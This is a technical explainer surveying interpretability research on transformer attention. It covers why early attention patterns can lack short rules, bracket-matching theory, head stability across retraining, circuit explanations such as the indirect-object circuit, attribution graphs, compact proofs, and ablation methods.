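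These examples show distribution more clearly than superposition. The 720 pairs far outnumber the six heads, but they aren't 720 separate computations, because most of the attention scores involve at least one piece that is nearly always active. The labels also need checking, since the automated system that assigned them missed that two query pieces respond mainly to tokens near the start of the text.

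The close analysis doesn't cover layer 0. That layer uses 3,709 pieces, including those in its feed-forward part, compared with 848 in layer 1, so a full account of it could be much longer.

### Removing attention outputs

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how the pieces work together on individual prompts. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. They removed pieces of the attention output at "v" in one layer at a time.

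| Attention output removed | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Layer 1 | 0.015 |
| Layer 2 | 0.02 |
| Layer 3, except for one piece | 0.498 |

Layer 3 is the model's last attention layer. Removing all of its outputs but one hardly changed the prediction, while removing the remaining one essentially destroyed it. Bushnaq and colleagues compare that output to a constant bias. They think the rest of the model depends on it to keep activations at their usual size, not for any information about the brackets. If so, a fixed vector could replace it, but they don't report trying this. It is unclear whether "all outputs" means every output in the layer or only the three kept in their account of this prompt.

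Layer 2 has a similar piece, but keeping only that one wasn't enough. When other pieces were also chosen to do as much damage as possible, the probability of ">" fell below 0.001. Layer 2 moves information about which kind of bracket is open, and without its output the model predicts other closing brackets instead.

On another prompt, the last attention layer does need to move information, so the bracket test doesn't show that the model can do without this layer in general. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. One output piece in layer 3 carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and removing this piece changes the top prediction to "his". The head pattern is also simple here, because the query and key pieces involved are active at almost every token and direct attention to the previous token.

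The same experiments show that a short account can leave out the role of early attention. For the princess prompt, six pieces are enough to raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, higher than in the full model. None of the six is in the attention part of layers 0 to 2. When Bushnaq and colleagues switched other pieces back on in the most damaging combination they could find, the probability dropped below 0.0005. An account trained to withstand such combinations needed 150 pieces, and even then the probability fell to 0.443.

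They found the same problem in the bracket prompt. They deleted the layer 1 attention outputs from an account with 158 pieces. When they switched off all the pieces outside the account, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1, as if layer 1 were irrelevant. When they set the outside pieces to do the most damage, it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 they got by removing the layer 1 attention outputs from the real model.

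The decomposition only partly passes the demanding test of damaging combinations. After 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, the model's predictions differed from the original model's by an average KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) of 0.83. After 320 steps, the average was 40.2. Some of this difference may come from combinations that nobody would use in practice, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't yet know how much robustness an explanation needs.

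## Why training can leave a pattern without a rule

Some attention patterns may have no rule because training never called for one. Training changes a model's weights to lower its loss, the number that measures how bad its predictions are, and an attention pattern affects the loss only through what the head writes. The attention formula determines how strongly training pushes on a single score. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the head's output $h_i$, then

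$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\; g_i \cdot \big(f(x_j) - h_i\big)$$

Training therefore adjusts a token's score only if attending more to that token would change the output in a way that affects the loss. In the head that distinguished French from Finnish, every token in a text has the same value. The difference in brackets is then zero, so training never corrects the pattern, and the scores can keep traces of the weights' random starting values.

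Such traces alone wouldn't look sparse, though, because untrained scores vary too little, and weight decay (a common training setting that pulls weights towards zero) shrinks the differences further. Training has to raise some scores, but which ones it raises can depend on chance. If attending to either of two tokens would lower the loss equally, the score of the token that starts with slightly more attention rises faster, because the gradient is proportional to the attention weight the token already has.

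### Matching brackets

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this freedom in a task simple enough for proofs. (Myopic methods examine one part of a model at a time.) The model reads a sequence of brackets of several types and predicts the next one. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. Earlier work had found heads that attend to exactly that open bracket. Wen and colleagues call this pattern stack-like, after the stack a programmer would use to keep track of open brackets, and asked whether a model has to learn it.

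Their main theorem is about transformers with two layers. It assumes that the first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on the bracket's type and depth, where depth is the number of brackets open at that point. Let $e_o$ and $e_c$ be the vectors of an opening bracket and its partner, and let $e_q$ and $e_{q'}$ be the vectors of any two closing brackets that could be the current token. To predict perfectly at every length, the second layer must satisfy

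$$(e_o - e_c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(e_q - e_{q'}) = 0$$

Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It requires the gap between two partners' scores to be the same whichever closing bracket is the current token.

To see why, compare the texts "(()" and "[()". The next closing bracket has to be ")" in the first and "]" in the second. Now insert many copies of the pair "[]" after the first bracket of each text. The right answers stay the same, because a closed pair has no effect on what may follow. But every copy adds the same vector $S$ to the second layer's weighted sum. If $v$ is the sum without the copies, then $\beta$ copies turn it into $v + \beta S$. The transformer in the theorem rescales this sum to length 1 straight away (which also cancels the softmax's division by the total):

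$$\frac{v + \beta S}{\lVert v + \beta S \rVert} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{S}{\lVert S \rVert} \quad \text{as } \beta \to \infty$$

Only $v$ differs between the two texts, and it drops out in the limit. The model would then make the same prediction for both, and one of them would be wrong. The only escape is for $S$ to be zero. With $s_q(o)$ and $s_q(c)$ for the scores of the two partners when the current token is $q$, and $f$ for their values with the mean subtracted, this requires

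$$e^{s_q(o)} f(o) + e^{s_q(c)} f(c) = 0$$

The two values must point in opposite directions, and the ratio of the two attention weights must make up for any difference in their lengths. The lengths don't depend on the current token, so the ratio can't either. Taking logarithms gives the balance condition.

Wen and colleagues also proved the converse for a suitable construction. If the first-layer vectors are linearly independent and the feed-forward part of the second layer is large enough, the attention scores only need to satisfy the balance condition. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of four, the condition imposes only 40 equations on the 102 scores that matter (including those for a start token), which leaves many ways to choose them.

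Uniform attention meets this condition because all the gaps are then zero. Each opening bracket adds a vector to the sum and its closing bracket subtracts the same vector, so only the vectors of unclosed brackets remain, and the feed-forward part can pick out the deepest one. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed to be uniform, and accuracy exceeded 99%. The attention pattern in such a model contains no information about the brackets, which the model tells apart only through their value vectors.

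A second theorem covers models that are nearly optimal rather than perfect. In these models, the contribution of a matched pair must shrink in proportion to $1/N$ for sequences of length $N$. But for two bracket types, equal odds of opening and closing, and the shortest length the theorem covers at depth four, the printed condition for near-optimality requires a loss below about $10^{-39}$. Ordinary training runs don't get near that, so the evidence for real models comes from the experiments.

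Inspecting weights instead of patterns has the same problem. Wen and colleagues proved that a large enough random transformer, with four times as many layers as some target model, almost certainly contains an approximation of that model, which appears once the right individual weights are pruned (set to zero). Some layers of the large network only have to pass their input along, and these can be at any depth. So for any single weight matrix in the large network, two ways of pruning can leave that matrix identical but make the network imitate different models, and someone who inspected only that matrix couldn't tell which model the network was imitating. The proof shows that such networks exist, but trained networks may rarely look like them.

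### What the trained bracket models learned

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time on sequences like those in training, but most of their second-layer patterns weren't stack-like. To measure how much the patterns differed, the researchers trained each kind of model from 40 random starts and summed the squared differences between the attention weights on one 16-bracket text.

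| Second-layer patterns compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with position information | 2.20 |
| Ordinary training, without it | 2.27 |
| Simple first layer, fixed in advance | 0.24 |
| Purely random patterns | 2.85 |

The ordinary models differ from one another almost as much as random patterns do. Random rows are fairly broad, which lowers that baseline. Two patterns that always put all their weight on different single tokens would score about 30 on this text. The result therefore shows large variation between runs but provides little evidence about sparse patterns in particular.

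When the first layer was fixed (third row of the table), different random starts led to similar patterns, even though the theorem allows as much variety as before. Wen and colleagues suspect that the simpler structure narrows the range of solutions training finds. Much of the variation in the ordinary models may come from first layers that differ between runs and pass different vectors to the second layer. Even with a fixed first layer, changing the learning rate or the form of the fixed vectors still changed the pattern a lot.

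The loss also constrains the models more than is apparent on short texts. The models did far worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, and among those with a fixed first layer, the ones that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues then added a penalty for changing a prediction when matched brackets are added at the start, which reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long sequences. So balance is part of how a good model works, but training mostly leaves open which balanced pattern the model uses.

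Even a regular attention pattern may be unnecessary for the task a model is trained on. When Wen and colleagues trained models to copy their input, some heads attended only to closing brackets. This seemingly purposeful pattern doesn't help with copying, which a model can do by passing each token straight up the residual stream.

### From the second layer to the first

The theorem varies the second layer and assumes that the first does something simple, so it doesn't prove that first-layer patterns can be arbitrary. The assumption concerns only the vectors that the first layer produces, and any first-layer pattern that produces suitable vectors satisfies it. But the bracket task limits which patterns would work, because depth depends on every earlier bracket. A head that put nearly all its weight on two or three of them would count badly.

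The gradient argument does carry over, because it holds for any head in any layer. How much freedom it leaves depends on the task and on what the other layers can do instead. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), the main circuit for matching distant brackets relies on attention in layer 1. One model trained from a different random initialisation reached comparable accuracy with a specialised layer 0 instead. An early layer's role can therefore depend on the training run, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

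### Retraining language models

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how much attention in language models depends on chance. They trained 26 small GPT-style architectures from scratch, with 50 runs for each architecture of 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 runs for each of 12 layers. For each head in one run, they searched the same layer of every other run for the head with the most similar attention patterns on 100 prompts. They measured similarity by the cosine between the two heads' patterns, treated as vectors, and averaged the best-match scores over all the other runs.

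In one 8-layer architecture, this stability score was about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the larger models, the least stable layer was generally near the middle. If first-layer patterns were mostly accidents of the random start, we'd expect the first layer to be less stable than later ones.

The score overstates the stability of early layers. Bali and colleagues found that heads within an early layer resemble one another more than heads within a middle layer do, which makes a close match easier to find. Broad patterns also match well, even if their small preferences differ. The top rows of a pattern count heavily because their weight is spread over few tokens. In an even spread over 50 tokens, the first three rows make up 41% of the squared length of the whole pattern, and the first row is the same in every head. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew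 from 5 to 50 tokens. Still, a score near 1.0 is hard to reconcile with first-layer heads that put most of their weight on different tokens in every run.

A pattern can be stable across training runs and still lack a short rule, because it may be a long list of useful token pairs. Pairs such as "Liber" and "tarian" should reappear in every run, unlike accidental overlaps. Comparing individual token pairs across runs could therefore separate the useful from the accidental, which a score for the whole pattern can't do.

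Training settings also affect how much chance matters. When Bali and colleagues switched to AdamW, an optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, heads became more stable in the deeper models, and perplexity barely changed. In most architectures, layers with larger query weights were less stable. This fits the idea that weight decay shrinks any weights the loss doesn't maintain, but Bali and colleagues tested only whether AdamW kept the heads' outputs smaller, which it did.

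A head's position in the network depends partly on chance. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked previous-token attention in the Pythia models and found that it appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps across random starts, but in different heads and layers. Claims about previous-token heads therefore apply to many training runs, but those that name a specific head, such as "head 3 in layer 2", may apply to only one.

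### Sparse patterns learned at random times

The timing is less regular for more specific skills. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts each. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated series of numbers. Models of the same size learned this at very different points in training, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

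The probability of the right answer jumped between two saved checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues put attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, keeping the earlier model's values. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model had mainly lacked the right patterns. The patterns they highlight are familiar, such as attention to the previous token and to an earlier copy. They excluded heads that were turning into attention sinks. In this case, chance affected when a model learned a regular pattern.

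Their synthetic task is closer to irregular patterns. Each sequence has 16 random input bits followed by 16 output bits. Each output bit indicates whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even. A table drawn at random before training assigns each output bit one of the 560 possible sets of three, so no short rule describes the choice. A one-layer transformer with eight heads learned the table in sudden steps, one output bit at a time. At one step, two heads jointly switched from nearly even attention to the three relevant bits. Models with different random starts learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

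Yet every run that solves this task has to find the same three bits for each output. The resulting pattern is sparse, has no rule shorter than the table, and is essential to the answer. Someone who saw only the attention weights might dismiss it as noise, but it would recur if the model were retrained. Runs can differ in how the work is divided among the heads, and if a run stops too early, some output bits still have no useful pattern. When Baherwani and colleagues added the true table to the attention scores, the model learned the task almost at once, so finding the pattern had been the hard part.

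### Random weights that already work

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left every attention and feed-forward weight at its random starting value. They trained only the input vectors for tokens and positions and the matrix that turns the final vector into predictions. With two layers and 1,024 dimensions, these models reached 100% accuracy on all four main tasks: addition modulo 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, looking up a value in a list, and deciding whether a sequence of parentheses balances. With 16 dimensions, accuracy dropped to between 1% and 87%. A wide random network contains many computations, and the trained input vectors steer the model into a small subspace that already contains a useful one.

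A model with random weights can still have structured attention patterns, because training the input vectors can change the whole table of first-layer scores. On the lookup task, the trained vectors produced attention much like an ordinary model's, with each value attending to its label and the question attending to the right value.

In another version of the experiment, Zhong and Andreas trained only the output matrix, which left the attention patterns unchanged. Accuracy fell to 0.4% on new modular sums, 17.7% on lookup and 27.3% on ten-digit addition, but stayed at 92.3% on parentheses. The starting weights are so small that attention begins nearly even, which suits the parentheses task because it is mostly counting. Zhong and Andreas see their results as confirming Wen and colleagues' claim that attention patterns for brackets can be quite arbitrary. The other three tasks show that the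 patterns can be much less arbitrary when the model has to find a particular token.

Random transformers have more trouble with language. On simple children's stories, a random transformer with 512 dimensions reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for fully trained models. It did about as well as a fully trained model with 32 dimensions. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether ordinary training refines the computations present at the start or builds different ones.

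### What retrained models share

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, accepts that training "selects for behavior, not circuitry" but draws a more hopeful conclusion, that researchers should look for what stays the same between runs when the parts differ. Schiffman's method finds directions along which a layer's activations vary a lot and that strongly affect the output. A small set of such directions is a "core" if the model still performs the task with only those directions and fails without them.

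In the first test, three one-layer transformers learned to predict a random process with four states, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but each model had a core of three dimensions out of 64. These cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions, yet after a linear change of coordinates they matched with a correlation of about 0.99.

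This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Four states centred on their average span at most three dimensions, and any two arrangements that span all three are related by a linear change of coordinates. Three models that only kept the four states apart would therefore match almost perfectly. The unrelated directions are also expected, because random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space overlap by about 0.05, and the measured overlaps were 0.02 to 0.04. The task doesn't require attention to earlier tokens, so the attention patterns could have differed freely.

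The results for language models are harder to dismiss. In six models from four families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, Schiffman found a single direction that controls whether the model prefers a singular or plural verb. Reversing the activation along this direction reversed the preference. Positions along it also correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families, although they had different designs and training texts.

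The shared direction appeared in late layers, and the cores from early layers had little effect. Early attention may still matter for grammar, because Schiffman looked at the last token of each prompt, and the information that the subject is plural may not have reached that position in the early layers. A shared direction in late layers is compatible with early layers that gather this information in different ways or in the same way.

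### Accident and function

Researchers can distinguish some of these possibilities by training the same architecture on the same data from several random starts, matching each head with its closest counterparts in the other runs, and checking which large attention entries recur. In the task with 16 random bits, the right entries would recur in every successful run once the heads' patterns were combined. In the bracket models, individual entries would vary, but the balance between partners would be closer to constant in the runs that handled long sequences well.

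But recurrence across training runs doesn't prove that an entry matters. Attention sinks appear in many models and contribute almost no content, and because all the runs share an architecture and an optimiser, they can produce the same useless pattern each time. Retraining large language models is also expensive, which is why much of this work uses small models or the Pythia runs.

Variation between training runs also doesn't prove that an entry is unused. Schiffman trained three models on addition modulo 53, which works like a clock with 53 hours. All three represented numbers as rotations, but with different sets of rotation speeds. The speeds were an accident of training, yet each model used its own set to compute its answers. An early attention pattern could likewise be an accident that the model's later layers have come to depend on.

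## What unexplained early attention does to circuit explanations

The usual measure of a head's effect on the output can be near zero for early heads that the model depends on. A low score is therefore not enough reason to leave first-layer heads out of a circuit when their attention patterns follow no known rule.

### Direct and indirect effects

A transformer makes its prediction from the residual stream at the last token, which is the sum of everything the layers wrote there. A final LayerNorm rescales this sum. The model then takes its dot product with a vector $u_t$ for each possible next token $t$, which gives the logits, the numbers that a softmax turns into probabilities. Direct logit attribution divides a logit among the parts of the sum. For the choice between tokens $t$ and $t'$, a head that wrote the vector $c$ gets

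$$\frac{(u_t - u_{t'}) \cdot c}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the number the final LayerNorm divides by on that text (its other steps are merged into the vectors $u$).

This measure covers only a head's direct effect on the prediction. A first-layer head might write "this name has occurred before" in a direction orthogonal to every $u_t$. Its attribution is then zero, even if a later head depends on that information to select the right name. Anything a head writes at an earlier token also gets zero attribution, because it can affect the prediction only after a later head moves it to the last position.

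The number of paths from a head's output to the prediction multiplies with each later layer. In GPT-2 small, the output of a head in layer 10 (counting from zero) can go straight to the prediction or through one of the 12 heads in layer 11, which makes 13 paths. For a head in layer 0, each of the 11 later layers offers the same 13 options, which makes $13^{11}$ paths, or about 1.8 trillion, without counting the feed-forward layers. Each path can also enter a head through its query, key or value. Most of these paths probably carry very little, but there are too many to check one by one.

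### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues avoided this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) by working backwards from the output. They studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across such prompts, the correct name's logit is on average 3.56 higher than the repeated name's, which corresponds to a probability about 35 times as high.

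They first looked for heads with a direct effect on this difference and found only a few, all in the last three layers. They then looked for the heads that influence those, and so on back to layer 0. The main chain looks like this, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

| Heads | Attend from | Attend to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signal a repeated name |
| 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | copy "John" to the next token |
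| two induction heads | second "John" | "went" | signal a repeated name |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | second "John" | steer later heads away from "John" |
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | "Mary" | copy "Mary" to the prediction |

The full circuit has 26 heads. Two of them lower the right answer's logit, and eight are backups that mostly take over when the usual copying heads are missing.

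The remaining three are early heads with less regular patterns, which Wang and colleagues called "fuzzy". Head 0.10 attends from the second "John" to the first, but also gives noticeable weight to the tokens in between. Head 5.8 puts less than 10% of its attention on the token that seems to be its target. Head 5.9 attends to its target and also to tokens before the first "John". All three affect the keys of the heads in layers 7 and 8, and the researchers suggested that they amplify a signal from the more regular heads.

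To test the circuit, they replaced the output of each attention head outside it with that head's average output on sentences of the same form but with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell only to 3.10, or 87% of the original. But the feed-forward layers, which the circuit doesn't explain, kept running, and the model can't do the task when all of them after the first are removed. The averages also contain whatever the ten other first-layer heads write on every sentence of that form. If one of those heads helps the model recognise the sentence form, its average output preserves that help, so the test doesn't measure it.

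A 13-head version without the fuzzy, backup and negative heads came even closer, within 0.1 of the full model, so this score doesn't justify including the irregular heads. A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compares the results. In the worst case found by a search, the two differed by 3.09. The full model can therefore do much of the task in ways that the circuit doesn't include.

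The account of the regular early heads also has gaps. Wang and colleagues identified heads 0.1 and 3.0 from their attention patterns on the test sentences and on random tokens. They ran out of time to check whether the query and key weights detect repeated tokens. For head 0.1, the first-layer table of token pairs makes that check possible. Kamoda and colleagues found that the head's token–token term favours the current token, which fits its proposed role. The circuit explanation also leaves out what the first feed-forward layer does, although this was the only feed-forward layer whose removal on its own damaged performance on the task.

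### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

Researchers who study larger models often use attribution graphs, which show how features contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt. They freeze the attention patterns, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment, to keep each contribution simple. The graph can show what a head moved, but the calculation leaves out why the head attended there.

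In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give examples of attribution graphs that don't explain why the model attended to a particular token. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has a strong connection from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". They concede that for many prompts the missing information makes the graphs useless.

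In another example, the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, or whether it is red, and must answer yes or no. For both colours, the graph traces the answer back to fairly general features at the word "banana", and the small differences between those features don't explain the different answers. The answers differ because one group of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they clash. A graph with frozen attention patterns that adds all the heads together hides the difference between these groups.

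### Explaining a score by pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues added two calculations to the graphs. The first splits a connection between two features among the heads that carry it. If the source feature has activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$ at position $j$, and the target has $a_t$ and $v_t$ at position $i$, head $h$ contributes

$$a_s\, a_t\, A^h_{ij}\; v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s$$

This only works if no path passes through a chain of heads. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and connected only features in adjacent layers. With this method, however, contributions through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear and may hold only for that one prompt.

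The other calculation explains the attention scores. It writes the residual stream at each token as a sum of features, a constant $b$ and an error $\varepsilon$, and multiplies out the score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \Big(\sum_f a_f v_f + b + \varepsilon_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_Q^\top W_K \Big(\sum_g a_g v_g + b + \varepsilon_j\Big)$$

Here $f$ runs over the features at the current token and $g$ over those at the earlier one. With 50 active features at each token, a single score has 2,500 feature pairs, which the researchers sort by size. The terms include the errors, so they always add up to the exact score, and a correct total is not evidence that the features explain the attention.

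In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt" combine a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for aunts' and uncles' names at "Sally", but only from the key calculation of the most important heads (about 3% to 10% of all heads). The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

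The "Sally" token must also have received the information that it follows "Aunt". The heads that move this information have high scores when the current token is a first name and the earlier token is a title, such as "Aunt" or "Mr." But a text can contain several titles, and the heads must select the one nearest to "Sally". Feature pairs alone don't identify the nearest title, and Kamath and colleagues left the effect of position for future work. This omission matters particularly for early heads, because many of them depend strongly on distance.

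The method also explains attention scores but not attention weights. In a row of 20 tokens, a token with a score of 3 gets about half the attention if all the others score 0, but only 11% if one of the others scores 5 instead. So explaining why a head attends to one token can require explaining why the others scored lower. The data for this are available, but someone has to look through them by hand. In a multiple-choice example, large error terms also blocked an attempt to find out how the model recognised the correct answer.

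When a first-layer pattern has no rule, this method produces a long list of feature pairs. First-layer features mostly correspond to tokens and positions, so sorting the pairs largely reproduces the relevant entries of the token-pair table. This explains why one row looks as it does, but we still have to consult the table again to predict the next row. Jermyn and colleagues could not rebuild full attention patterns from a manageable number of feature pairs, which is consistent with this.

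Freezing attention remains common. *ADAG* (2026), a system that automatically builds and describes attribution graphs, still blocks the influence that passes through queries and keys. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026), which applies attribution graphs to image generators, also holds the attention weights fixed. By contrast, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) calculates how features affect queries and keys in a model trained to use fewer attention connections, and Bushnaq and colleagues split the attention scores of one early layer, though not layer 0, into pairs of weight pieces.

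### Proofs as a test of explanations

A circuit explanation can pass every test researchers thought of and still fail elsewhere. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter standard. Running a small model on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but someone who understands the model should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation. The proof has to assume the worst case wherever the explanation has a gap.

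They tried this on the max-of-k task, in which a model reads k numbers and outputs the largest. Their main experiments used four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives 16.8 million possible inputs. They trained 151 models with one layer, one attention head and no feed-forward part, and the models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

These models are about as easy to explain as a transformer can be. The head attends more to larger numbers, whatever the current number is, and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The part of the score table that follows this rule is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest part.

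The table below lists some of the proofs, with the approximate number of arithmetic operations each one takes.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about clearly smaller numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Also bound the score errors without multiplying out the weights | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

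Restricting the check to inputs with at most three distinct numbers cuts the work by a factor of about four million. This restricted check is enough because the head's output is a weighted average. If the model is right when each smaller number appears separately with the largest, it is also right when they appear together.

The later proofs use more of the explanation but guarantee less. The last one saves hardly any work because Gross and colleagues found no shortcut for the part about what the head copies. Parts of a model that barely affect its output can also make a bound much weaker. The direct path from the current number to the output contributes almost nothing in these models, but one crude way of bounding it reduced the proven accuracy to about 0.0003%.

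### Small errors without structure

The main cause of the loss is the part of the scores that the rule doesn't cover. In the model they studied most closely, Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each of the four matrices that produce the scores (two for the tokens, plus the query and key weights). The remainder of each matrix looked like noise, and when they multiplied the remainders together, the largest difference between two entries in the same row was under 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes the score by about 7 in the same units, so the error is too small to change the ranking.

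A proof that avoids this multiplication has to bound the error another way. The best known limit on each matrix's effect on any vector gives a bound of 43, or about six steps on the scale from 0 to 63. A measure of each matrix's size that needs less computation gives 2,732, or about 390 steps. More careful methods reduced the bound to 5.67, three times the true value, and an otherwise similar method that needs less computation gave 97.

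The bounds are loose because they allow for remainders that combine in the most damaging way. The remainders mostly don't combine this way in the trained model, but the proof can't rule it out without a short argument for why, and there isn't one. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks no such argument exists.

The remainder wasn't pure noise either. When they replaced its entries with random ones of the same size, the largest difference within a row was usually around 1.31, about four standard deviations below the true figure. The errors were larger for larger numbers. They guess that the largest number in such inputs usually leads by a wider margin, so errors there do less harm and training does less to remove them. Whether something is called "structureless" or "unstructured" depends on which structures someone has looked for.

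Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends compact proofs to models with several layers by using a crosscoder, a network that describes the activations of many layers with a single set of features. If the description is off by at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ before layer $l$, then afterwards it is off by at most

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

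where $K_l$ is the most the layer can magnify any difference and $\delta_l$ is the new error made there. Suppose each of 12 layers can double a difference. An error of 0.01 in the last layer stays at 0.01, but the same error in the first layer can grow to about 20. An unexplained remainder in early attention is therefore the most expensive kind for a proof of this form.

The method gave useful guarantees only for single feed-forward layers, not for a whole model, and the paper has no explicit error formula for attention. One source of error was the interaction between features that act on the same neuron, which was reduced by penalizing it during the crosscoder's training. With the penalty, the strongest feature at each neuron was enough to retain about 60% of a feed-forward layer's performance, compared with 10% without it. However, stronger versions of the penalty made the crosscoder's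 description of the model less accurate.

### Bounding the remainder or withholding the label

One response to these failures is to keep treating the remainder as noise but estimate its typical effect instead of its worst case. A hundred errors of size 0.1 can add up to 10, but if they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum is typically about 1. Gross and colleagues suggest that guarantees about typical cases might make proofs practical. Such guarantees require the errors to be roughly independent, though, and even in their own small models the remainder was not entirely random.

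Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, show that the approach can work well for a narrower purpose. On the indirect-object task, they split each of GPT-2 small's attention scores into 64 terms, using the directions along which the head's query–key product acts most strongly. They define noise as the largest set of terms that sums to zero or less. If the terms were 6, 3, 1, −0.5 and −1, the last three would be noise. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, often two or three, and these were enough to trace which earlier heads had shaped a score.

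But they chose the noise separately for each pair of tokens in each text, so a term they treated as noise in one text may still have a large effect in another. They also analysed only cases where a head puts more than half of its attention on one token, and excluded attention to the first token. A first-layer head has no earlier heads to trace, so the method can simplify its attention scores but can't trace them further back.

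The other response is not to call a circuit explained until its first step has a rule. That may seem too strict, because incomplete explanations can still make correct predictions. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 finds the right name, "Mary", by ruling out the repeated one, "John", then repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When they added a sentence that mentions her again, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, it did so in 0.4%. They admit that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. In the new sentences, the model also attended to the second "Mary", which their explanation doesn't cover.

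How researchers should handle unexplained early attention depends on what they claim about the circuit. If the claim covers only average behaviour on a fixed kind of text, they can measure the attention's effect on that text and show that it is small. A claim about all texts needs either a rule for the early attention pattern or a bound on the error it can cause, and the bounds available so far are too loose for language models. Without either, researchers can still claim that a circuit explains how later layers use the information they receive, as long as they state that the first layers' choice of tokens remains unexplained.

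## How to test whether an early attention layer matters

Researchers test whether a model depends on its early attention by changing that attention and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. They can remove a head's output, or keep the head and change only where it attends. These two tests can give opposite results for the same head.

Suppose a head attends to three tokens, the third of which is the current token. Their values are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and their attention weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The head outputs 0.80 + 0.11 + 0.09 = 1.00.

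| Intervention | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| Output set to zero | 0 |
| Uniform weights | 1.00 |
| All weight on the current token | 0.90 |
| First token cut, other weights left alone | 0.20 |
| First token cut, other weights scaled up | 1.00 |

A weighted average of these values always lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so moving the attention keeps the output within 0.1 of 1. Zeroing the output changes it by about 1, which is ten times as much. If the values are close to 1 in every text, the output acts as a constant, like the one Bushnaq and colleagues suspected in their model's last layer. The rest of the model may depend on that constant even though it hardly matters where the head attends.

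### Replacing the output

Zero ablation removes a head's output and lets all later layers run on the altered residual stream:

$$h_i \to 0$$

If removing the head leaves the predictions unchanged, the model can do without it on those texts. If the predictions get worse, the head may still have contributed only a constant output.

Mean ablation keeps the constant by using the head's average output over $N$ texts:

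$$h_i \to \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_i^{(n)}$$

Replacing a head's output with its average over $N$ texts removes only the differences between texts. If this does no harm, the model doesn't need those differences on the texts tested. But the average still contains whatever the $N$ texts have in common. It can also be a vector that the head never writes. For example, if a head distinguishes French from Finnish by writing 1 or −1, its average over an equal mix of the two is 0.

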